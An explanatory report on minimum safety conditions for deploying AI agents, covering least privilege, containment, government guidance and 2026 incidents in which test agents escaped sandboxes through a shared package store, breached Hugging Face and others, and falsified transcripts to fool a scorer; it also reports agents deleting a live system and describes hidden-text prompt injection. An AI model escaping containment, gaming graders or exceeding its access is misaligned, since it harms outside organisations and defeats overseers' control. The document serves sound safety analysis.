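# Minimum safety conditions for deploying AI agents in the real world

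## What it means to connect an AI agent to the world

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or machines, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do office work, and some of these agents send messages, spend money or change records. An agent can do these things only after someone connects it to the world, which means giving it the access and authority to affect people or systems outside its test environment. A minimum safety condition is a requirement that must be met before anyone connects an agent.

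The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most agents as planning, deciding and acting over several steps with some independence.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot built on a language model takes in text and returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused his claim, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). The chatbot itself only gave false information and did not move any money.

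An AI agent runs a model in a loop. The software around the model supplies a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces a plan and a first step, usually a tool call, which is a structured request to search a database, run a script or send a message. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The model then uses the updated record to produce the next step. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished, the agent reaches a preset limit or a person stops it. Some agents can control a whole computer, including its browser, clicking and typing anywhere a person could.

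A shop that sells kitchen goods online might set up an agent to handle refunds, with access to the shop's email, customer records and account with a payment company. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the email, looks up the order, checks the date and price against the refund policy, instructs the payment company to return the money, marks the order as refunded and writes back to the customer. The last three steps change something outside the model.

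When an agent works in a loop, its mistakes can grow. *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, an April 2026 blog post from United Nations University, gives the example of an agent asked to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent tries a script, which produces an error. The agent edits the code, finds that a component is missing, and installs it, which causes a new conflict. It may end up reinstalling the whole system without asking anyone, even though each step looks reasonable given the one before it. A chatbot that misread the same request would only have given a useless answer.

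The shop is invented, but Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported a similar real case. Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored its company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

A house-sitter with a full set of keys can open every room, read the post and drive the car. The owner has asked the sitter to feed the cat until Sunday. What the keys make possible corresponds to an agent's action space: everything it is technically able to do with its tools and permissions. The cat and the Sunday correspond to its permitted-action zone, the part of the action space that it has authority to use, with limits of place, time, amount and purpose. (Makers of automated vehicles draw a similar boundary round the conditions a car can handle, and call it the operational design domain.)

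If the shop gives the refund agent its passwords, the agent can write to anybody, delete any customer's record and pay out whatever the account holds. Its permitted-action zone might cover only refunds of up to £100 each, paid to the card used for the order, when the order is less than 30 days old and the customer reports a fault or a missing parcel. Most of the trouble comes from actions that the agent can take but that fall outside this zone.

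IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach its goal. An agent that can search every file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change any of the files, has high autonomy and a small action space. An agent that can browse the web and rewrite files, but needs a person to approve each step, has low autonomy and a large action space.

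Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs, only for as long as it needs it. The sitter gets the front-door key and returns it on Sunday. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe an everyday violation, in which a calendar bot can see everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person who asked. Least privilege shrinks the action space, but seldom to the permitted-action zone, because an agent that can send email can still send the wrong email.

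Containment consists of technical barriers outside the model that keep the agent's actions within a set environment. For example, a shop's payment company can reject every refund above £100 that the shop's agent requests, regardless of what the model has concluded about the customer's story.

Restraint is an agent's own disposition not to take unauthorised or harmful actions that it could take. A sitter shows restraint by leaving the diary on the bedside table unread. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that lacked restraint when booking gym classes. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

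Models seem to differ considerably in restraint. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave six assistants the same hopeless task in a simulation: try everything to recover £350 for a cancelled train after the claims deadline had passed. According to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, xAI's Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one MP's office, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve simulated weeks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the passenger's mother, which it had learned of from a confidential email. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because each was run only once, in one scenario, and the instruction almost invited excess. Still, the differences are hard to attribute to the task, since all six models had the same one.

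In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A refund agent cannot avoid this risk, because its job is to read mail from strangers. A complaint about a kettle can include white text on a white background, with an instruction to send £900 to a different account. A successful attacker needs no password and can use whatever the agent can reach. The possible damage therefore depends on the agent's action space, however small its permitted-action zone is.

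### Three kinds of condition

Some conditions limit what an agent can do, such as read-only access to records or a cap on payments. An engineer can check these without knowing much about the model. Other conditions concern how the agent behaves within those limits, such as whether an agent that handles a shop's refunds consults a person when a claim looks odd, or stops when told to. Checking these requires testing the agent's behaviour. The remaining conditions concern evidence and accountability, such as test results from circumstances like the shop's, logs that record each refund and the reason for it, and a named person who answers for mistakes. Aviation and the process industries have a developed form of such evidence, called the safety case.

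The six agencies' guide groups risks in roughly the same way, under headings that include privilege, behaviour and accountability. It also has headings for faulty configuration and for the complex structure of multi-agent systems, which span more than one category.

A shop would be unwise to rely on only one kind of safeguard. The £100 cap lets through a £90 refund to a customer who lies, and a thousand more like it in a night. The model's own restraint might catch the pattern, but a model that behaved well in tests may behave differently under an attack that no tester tried. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Logs don't stop anything by themselves, and they can mislead when the limits on an agent's reach are poor. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement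 agent, inherits the agent's excessive privileges and approves payments under its identity. The audit log looks legitimate, which delays detection.

### When a condition is a minimum

Most published advice on agents consists of recommended practices, which an organisation weighs against cost and convenience. A minimum condition must be met before an agent is connected at all, regardless of cost, convenience or how useful the agent would be.

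Few requirements should count as minimum safety conditions. To qualify, a requirement must have a yes-or-no answer that someone can check before connecting the agent, and its failure must be able to lead to serious harm that nothing else in the set-up would stop in time. For the refund agent, a payment limit that the model cannot override is a candidate, because without it one planted instruction could empty the account overnight. A monthly customer satisfaction survey is good practice but not a minimum condition. Many requirements fall between these two, and the same requirement may be essential in one deployment and optional in another. For example, most people would insist on human approval for the sale of a house, but few would for a change of meeting time.

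Booking a meeting differs from a house sale largely because it can be reversed. IMDA notes that an agent can rebook a meeting it booked wrongly. But an email to an outside party can't be unsent, and a contract or sale creates obligations that remain after someone spots the error. Audits and complaints come after the event, so they protect only against errors that can still be corrected. Safeguards against other errors have to act beforehand.

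Dayos, a company that sells automation software, varies how much its own IT support agent can do without an engineer by type of ticket, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60 per cent of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, such as updates to the chart of accounts, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, which includes security changes and the release of software into live use.

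However, an action that can be reversed in principle may be hard to reverse in practice. The shop may be entitled to claim back a mistaken refund, but it has to find the customer, ask for the money, and perhaps go to court. Mistakes that are a nuisance ten at a time become a loss when there are ten thousand. Digital Today reported that a beverage maker's AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left hundreds of thousands of surplus units. The damage came from the volume of orders, since any one of them could presumably have been cancelled easily if someone had noticed.

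### OpenAI's list of 2023

An early statement of the problem came from OpenAI. In 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, asked what would prevent the failure, hijacking and abuse of agents, and at which stage of building or using them. They treated agency as a matter of degree, rising with the complexity of the goals and environments a system can handle, its adaptability, and how little supervision it needs. They proposed seven practices:

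1. Evaluate suitability for the task. The deployer or user tests the agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Small error rates compound over long tasks: an agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100, with independent errors, completes fifty steps without a slip only about 60 times in 100.
2. Constrain the action space and require approval. A person authorises steps such as a large irreversible payment, and some actions stay off limits altogether.
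3. Set default behaviours. Where the user has expressed no preference, the agent takes the least disruptive course, and it asks when the goal is unclear.
4. Make activity legible. The user can see a ledger of actions and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.
5. Monitor automatically. A second AI system reviews the first, at the risk that one malicious input hijacks both.
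6. Make actions attributable. An identifier links the agent to a person or company that others can hold to account.
7. Keep the agent interruptible. The user can always shut it down, together with any further agents it has started, and a prepared fallback deals with half-finished work.

Shavit and colleagues described this outline as initial and insufficient even for the systems of the day. It contained nothing on protecting agents from hijackers. They also doubted that hard-coded limits would hold as agents improved, since an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to take it. One of their open questions was how to test a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, without the risk that the agent breaks out.

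The paper is now dated. Its reference point was GPT-4, which could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and it was written before the breaches of 2026 made the question about sandboxes a practical one. Its list is still useful as a record of what a leading developer thought prudent in 2023, but it does not establish which of the seven items should be required for deployment.

### Who could impose a condition

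Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The company that deployed the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate them, and the airline could have required a person's consent. Each of them can therefore blame the others for the purchase.

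The refund agent involves similar parties. The model's developer shapes how it responds to instructions planted in an email, and can refuse to release a model that responds badly. The shop deploys the agent and chooses its permissions, and tends to be the first party held legally responsible. The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that retailers in Australia are responsible under consumer law for what their bots tell shoppers about refunds.

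The payment company operates the system on which the agent acts, so it can cap refunds or require a person's confirmation for every agent that uses the system, including those whose owners took no precautions. The gym with the waiting list had the same control over its own system.

An insurer could make coverage depend on such precautions. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London began offering policies through the startup Armilla for businesses facing claims over AI products that underperform, according to PYMNTS. A state can set rules for all businesses at once. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California will have to try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

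## The breaches of 2026 and the call to keep capable models offline

During 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations. In most of the cases now public, developers were still training or testing the agents, and nobody had chosen to connect them to anything. To measure how well a model can attack software, a developer gives it software to attack, switches off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and runs it in a sandbox to contain the attack. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their agents reached outside organisations anyway. Safety conditions that apply only when a product goes on sale would not have protected those organisations.

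### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

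The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks them to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold, but most of the activity came from agents on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The agents worked in separate sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but every agent could install software from the same internal package store with the same credentials. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes this setup as a balance between security and usefulness, since some tasks needed extra software or web pages.

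There had been problems with the store for two months. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It kept looking for a workaround and tried to break out through the store, but failed. Over the following days, other agents left notes in the store asking one another for missing files. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the store, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden connections.

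On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept control until 4 July, when they used the store so heavily that it went down. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents began to exploit another, previously unknown weakness and reached the internet again.

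Once online, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the web and used them along with flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had designed the environment to be isolated, but the isolation depended on a piece of shared software that every agent could write to. Monitoring worked better than the outcome suggests, since alerts went off on 27 June and 5 July and staff investigated both times. But OpenAI had no rule that an alert of this kind stops the run until somebody has explained it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.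 OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI also took longer to stop the agents than one might expect of a company that owns the models and the computers they run on. An alert on 19 July led it to halt the ExploitGym runs. It reported that all work on the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July. It ended training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had overlooked.

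Hugging Face had to discover the attack itself. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not tell Hugging Face that its agents were involved until 20 July, nine days after they first got into the production systems.

Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them, examined the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

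Many of these agents had mistakenly received a task that was impossible because the vulnerability could not be exploited. They set out to fool the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive it, including by falsifying the transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had succeeded in doing so, always on a small scale.

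Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one judged it malicious and stayed out. The agents could therefore see the boundary of the permitted-action zone, but most of those active on the message board crossed it. A written scope gives a monitor something to check against, but stopping these agents required a barrier that did not depend on their agreement.

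The agents broke into another company to do better in a test, but accounts differ on what they were looking for. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face reported that they were searching its datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigation was only partly independent. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that while drafting they were aware a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so OpenAI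 is the only source for the account of the 27 June alert, though a company has little reason to invent a mistake of that kind.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that adding the software and instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Claims that favour OpenAI warrant more caution, and no outsider has confirmed this one. If the figure is right, ordinary customers face a much smaller risk than Hugging Face did, and the tests that developers run with safeguards removed need the strongest containment.

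### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In more than 141,000 test runs, it found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to InfoCom. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* dated the earliest to April. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public software library for the Python programming language, and it reached 15 systems before it was removed.

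The agents in these cases could reach the internet without bypassing any barrier, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected. Trying to load an outside website from the test machine would have revealed the mistake. The models' instructions falsely described an offline simulation. This weakened whatever restraint the models had, because breaching a simulated target would harm no one. Monitoring also failed, since Anthropic found the breaches only when it reviewed old runs. Two of the companies learned from Anthropic that they had been breached.

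Meta confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had breached another company after a similar error in a test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed the limits of a sandbox built on a testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. Both cases come from InfoCom's summary of press reports, and both again resulted from inadequate isolation.

In other cases, AI companies were slow to tell people what their models had done. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists several examples. Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it. In June, OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which handles the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI told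 the government in September, 84 days later. An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days.

Evidence can be lost during such delays. Many organisations keep their access logs for 90 days, so an agency that learns of an intrusion after 84 days has six days left to save the record of what the intruder did. Among the missing safety conditions, prompt notice was the one whose absence most clearly harmed Services Australia in practice. Isolation should have prevented the visit, but Services Australia had no control over how OpenAI ran its agents. Prompt notice would at least have let it check its systems and cancel any remaining access.

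The Mitiga co-founder counts about 30 unauthorised actions by agents that the four American developers disclosed between July and October, and he thinks the true number is probably above 80. By his count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells protection against intrusions. The developers' figures also have a weakness, because each company decides what to look for in its own records and what to publish.

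### Two agents in ordinary use

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a production environment, a live system that customers were using. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon disputed that the AI was at fault. It blamed a person's misconfigured access permissions and said any other tool could have caused the same problem.

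Even if Amazon's explanation is right, a safety condition on scope was missing. Kiro had more access than the job needed, which violated the principle of least privilege. Requiring a second person to approve any deletion of a live system would also have prevented the deletion. Deleting and rebuilding can be a sensible way to repair a test system, so it is hard to rely on the agent's judgment to tell a test system from a live one.

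The gym-booking assistant that the Australian Signals Directorate described also had more access than its task required. It was able to remove another person from the waiting list, which it didn't need to do to book a class for one person. The gym could have prevented this by letting each login change only its own bookings.

Isolation could not have helped in either case, because Kiro had to reach Amazon's systems to repair them and the assistant had to reach the gym. Once an agent is in ordinary use, protection has to come from narrower permissions and from requiring approval for irreversible steps.

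### The open letter of 13 October

On 13 October 2026, a group of scientists published an open letter asking developers to disconnect their most dangerous models from the internet, at least for now. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the 2018 Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories, CNA around 400 and dpa-AFX 463 from 34 countries, while InfoCom counted 499 six days later. The totals probably differ because signatures kept arriving.

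The letter makes three recommendations, which dpa-AFX quotes in full. First, organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models (those that can find and exploit weaknesses in software) should immediately adopt high-assurance containment and "initially default to air gapping" the models, which means separating them completely from outside networks. Second, governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise ways of containing models that need a connection and to track containment failures. Third, organisations should have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

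METR had already asked for something close to the last of these. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Without such a duty, the public record depends on companies' willingness to publish their own mistakes.

LeCun did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk from AI. Much of the evidence supports his point about engineering failures. A partner left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, Meta made a similar mistake, and OpenAI gave all its agents the same credentials and let a run continue after an alert. According to the letter itself, ordinary security practice would have prevented some of the breaches.

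OpenAI's case fits the description less well. Its agents discovered flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, shared what they learned with one another, and got out again within days of the first repairs. An engineer who had followed normal practice might still have lost control of them. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

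Both explanations of the breaches support an air gap. If bad engineering caused them, the remedy is better engineering, and an air gap is a simple and dependable form of it. It has no list of approved websites to misconfigure and no package store through which an agent can reach the internet. If the models' own conduct is to blame, the case for an air gap is stronger. The disagreement matters more for what should come afterwards. LeCun's diagnosis suggests that well-built containment would be enough. The signatories also want research on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend, because they expect containment alone to fail.

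Disconnection has drawbacks, and some of them affect the tests themselves. Agents often need more software halfway through a task, which is why OpenAI gave them the package store. Staff running an air-gapped test have to predict what the agents will need and copy it in beforehand. If they forget something, the task may become impossible, and impossible tasks helped cause the trouble at OpenAI. The 8 May agent first attacked the store because it could not reach a set of online files. So a developer that disconnects its tests also has to check that an agent can complete them offline.

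Keeping capable models offline would also deprive defenders of some of their help. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would soon become far more common, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the possible targets. It argued that the same advances were already helping defenders repair old weaknesses. The letter also called for the leading AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. An air-gapped model could still search a copy of a hospital's software for flaws, but it would be much less useful during an attack, when defenders have to watch live traffic and respond within minutes. Defenders do need this help, although the companies that sell these models have an interest in saying so.

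Most commercial agents couldn't do their jobs behind an air gap. A refund agent, for example, needs a connection to read its email and return money. The letter's wording covers deployment as well as testing, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the July attack. Taken literally, the recommendation would disconnect a product that people were using for ordinary work. NDTV describes a narrower request to disconnect models during testing. The signatories do not seem to expect every model to go offline, since they also discuss models that stay connected. According to InfoCom, they want those models' permissions to reflect how hard their behaviour is to predict.

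The air gap is meant to apply "initially", until an international body has standardised something better, but no such body exists. Until one does, each company would decide for itself when the initial period was over. CNA reported that the signatories regard voluntary commitments as inadequate. Their letter came a month after six large companies signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

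An air gap is convincing as a minimum condition for one kind of work, testing a cyber-capable model with its safeguards removed. An engineer can check before the run whether any route to an outside network exists. If one does, outside parties may suffer serious harm before anyone notices, as Hugging Face did. The burden of working offline falls mostly on the developer, which can plan for it. A developer that cannot run a test offline would need to show that some other barrier is about as strong, and such barriers can easily fail, as the package store did.

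### The American guidance on incidents

Three days after the letter, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance with ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order requires it.

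The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains it as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction, and that compromises the limits its operator had set on the task or on human oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the target. Unauthorised payments and machine movements would count, as well as hacks. The guidance defines near misses separately, so that a company can record a failed escape like that of 8 May before a successful one follows.

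The agencies recommend looser limits on network access than the scientists do. They say operators should give agents only the access their tasks require and let them reach only approved addresses, through a gateway the operator monitors. OpenAI's package store was a controlled route of roughly this kind. The agencies try to account for weaknesses in such routes by telling operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They advise operators to test the controls by attacking them before relying on them, and to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its permitted access.

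Several of the other practices address what went wrong at OpenAI in June and July. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes. Operators should have shutdown policies for when an agent does something unintended, a monitor fails, or an agent tampers with a monitor. Before restarting after an incident, they should confirm that every layer of containment works and that the new controls would have caught the original failure, for example by replaying the agent's steps. Under such a shutdown policy, the alert of 27 June should have ended the run. The check before a restart might not have been enough on 7 July, because the agents went on to use a flaw that nobody had yet found.

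In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder complains that the guidance addresses the companies that run the tests and neglects those that the agents hit. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia was testing an agent when it became a victim. He also objects that the monitoring practices cover the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but leave out the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other people's systems. These accounts and tokens are what a victim can see and cancel.

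The complaint is partly unfair. One of the practices, which he acknowledges, is for developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But all the practices are voluntary, and the delays of 2026 show how long a company may take when it can choose. OpenAI, for example, took 84 days to notify Australia. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

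A second gap affects deployed agents more than tests. The guidance treats actions caused by an attacker as instructed, so it does not count a prompt injection as a control incident. This distinction helps a developer learn whether its model misbehaved unprompted. But a shop whose agent pays £900 to a stranger because of hidden text in an email needs the same help to stop the agent and trace the payment as it would if the agent had acted on its own.

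NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions by AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. At a NIST workshop in May, participants called for contracts that state when a supplier must report an incident and what it must do afterwards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such contracts would protect an AI company's customers, but they would not have helped the three companies that Gemini breached unless those companies were Google customers.

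## Government guides that limit what an agent may reach

Governments have published advice for organisations that deploy agents since January 2026, when Singapore's IMDA released the first version of its framework. Version 1.5 followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. That month the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies issued a guide for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. One of the six, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), added interim advice on 20 August in response to the year's incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. All of this advice mainly covers the access an organisation gives its agent, but Singapore and the six agencies disagree about how much access is acceptable today.

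### Grading a use case by risk

IMDA treats risk as a combination of a failure's severity and its likelihood. Severity depends on five factors: how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can reach outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. Likelihood depends on another five: how freely the agent chooses its steps, how complex the task is, whether the agent is exposed to outside systems, whether another company supplies or runs it, and how complicated the whole system is.

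Access to outside systems appears in both lists. An agent with this access can leak data or overload somebody else's server, and it also reads material that an attacker may have written. An agent that summarises internal meetings would rate low on most of the factors. The kitchen shop's refund agent would rate high on severity, because it handles customers' personal details, moves money and writes to people outside the shop. The shop could reduce the likelihood of failure by giving the agent a fixed procedure to follow. IMDA also suggests tracing how untrusted data moves through a system, which for the shop means following a customer's email from the inbox to the payment instruction.

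IMDA supplies no points, weights or pass mark. Dayos, the automation company with three levels of IT ticket, used its own scoring system. Two shops could therefore put the same refund agent in different categories and both claim to have followed the framework. Once an organisation has set its limits, it decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

IMDA gives stricter advice about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat apps such as Telegram. Its makers launched it with few security controls. IMDA advises against using it unmodified on systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and against installing it on a main work device that holds sensitive data. IMDA also warns against building a single agent with unrestricted access.

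### Limits outside the model

IMDA wants organisations to block any tool an agent should not use, because the agent may "forget" a written instruction to leave it alone. It also wants them to build the order of steps into the software when a task must follow a certain order. Least privilege then depends on settings that an engineer can inspect.

One of IMDA's case studies applies this to money. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The agent works out salaries and government contributions, validates expense claims and checks account details before the money goes out. The company controls it in four steps:

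1. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expenses and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin.
2. The company keeps identity numbers, salaries and bank details in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the computer's hardware. The agent sees only reference codes and the reasons why items were flagged, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing an account number.
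3. Every action the agent requests goes through the protected area, which compares it with the credential and blocks anything outside the limits. It makes no difference whether the agent reasoned badly or obeyed a hidden instruction.
4. A tamper-proof log records each step, including the blocked ones.

The credential defines a permitted-action zone by purpose, period and amount, and the hardware keeps the agent's action space close to that zone. Few organisations match the two so closely. A plausible false expense claim below the cap could still get through, and the scheme depends on the director entering the right figures. Terminal 3 sells this kind of privacy infrastructure, and the case study does not report how many actions the checks blocked or missed.

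Stability Solutions, another company in the framework, took a looser approach. It builds blockchain infrastructure and gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate work between teams. It was much stricter with its first public-facing agent, which has only a selected set of data. Employees also vet messages from outsiders before that agent receives them. IMDA recommends least privilege, yet it presents this approach as an example of responsible deployment. The company reasons that outsiders can't easily access the internal agents, but one malicious document that reached them could expose a great deal.

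### An identity for each agent

If ten agents share one login, a log of payments can't show which agent made each one. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and that the organisation link it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. A central register should list every agent and its permissions. Those permissions should expire, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. They should also not exceed the permissions of the person who granted them, so that a shop assistant who isn't allowed to see the shop's accounts can't set up an agent to see them.

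The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want systems to refuse any agent or key missing from the register, and to check an agent's authority at every request. In their example, the owner of a customer support agent that looks up account information adds a scheduling component from another company and gives that component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses earlier approvals that the system never rechecked, and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

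IMDA concedes that current identity systems handle agents poorly. Most are designed for fixed permissions and a single user, but an agent may work for several people with different permissions, or create other agents to help it. A small shop with one agent can avoid most of these difficulties, but a company with hundreds may not find a product that fully meets the advice.

These measures help an organisation keep track of its own agents. According to Professional Security, the NCSC also says that if an agent communicates with other people's systems, its operator should make it as easy as possible for those people to see where the activity comes from. This would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had attacked it. But an agent that has escaped its limits is unlikely to label its own traffic, so the operator would need to add the label at a gateway the agent can't avoid.

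### The agencies' ceiling on risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or an attacker steals its identity. Design and configuration risks come from poor choices in setting up the system, as with the scheduling component. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or when someone manipulates it into doing harm. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime, for example, might turn off security updates because they require a restart. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider had no authority to request this.

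Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems. A small planning flaw can make agents pass the same unclear task back and forth until the system slows down, and one agent may then accept another's made-up answer as fact. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to trace an error to the agent that caused it, as can happen when several agents have each handled part of a payment and the logs are scattered.

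Because of these dangers, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should consider whether a simpler solution would work. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

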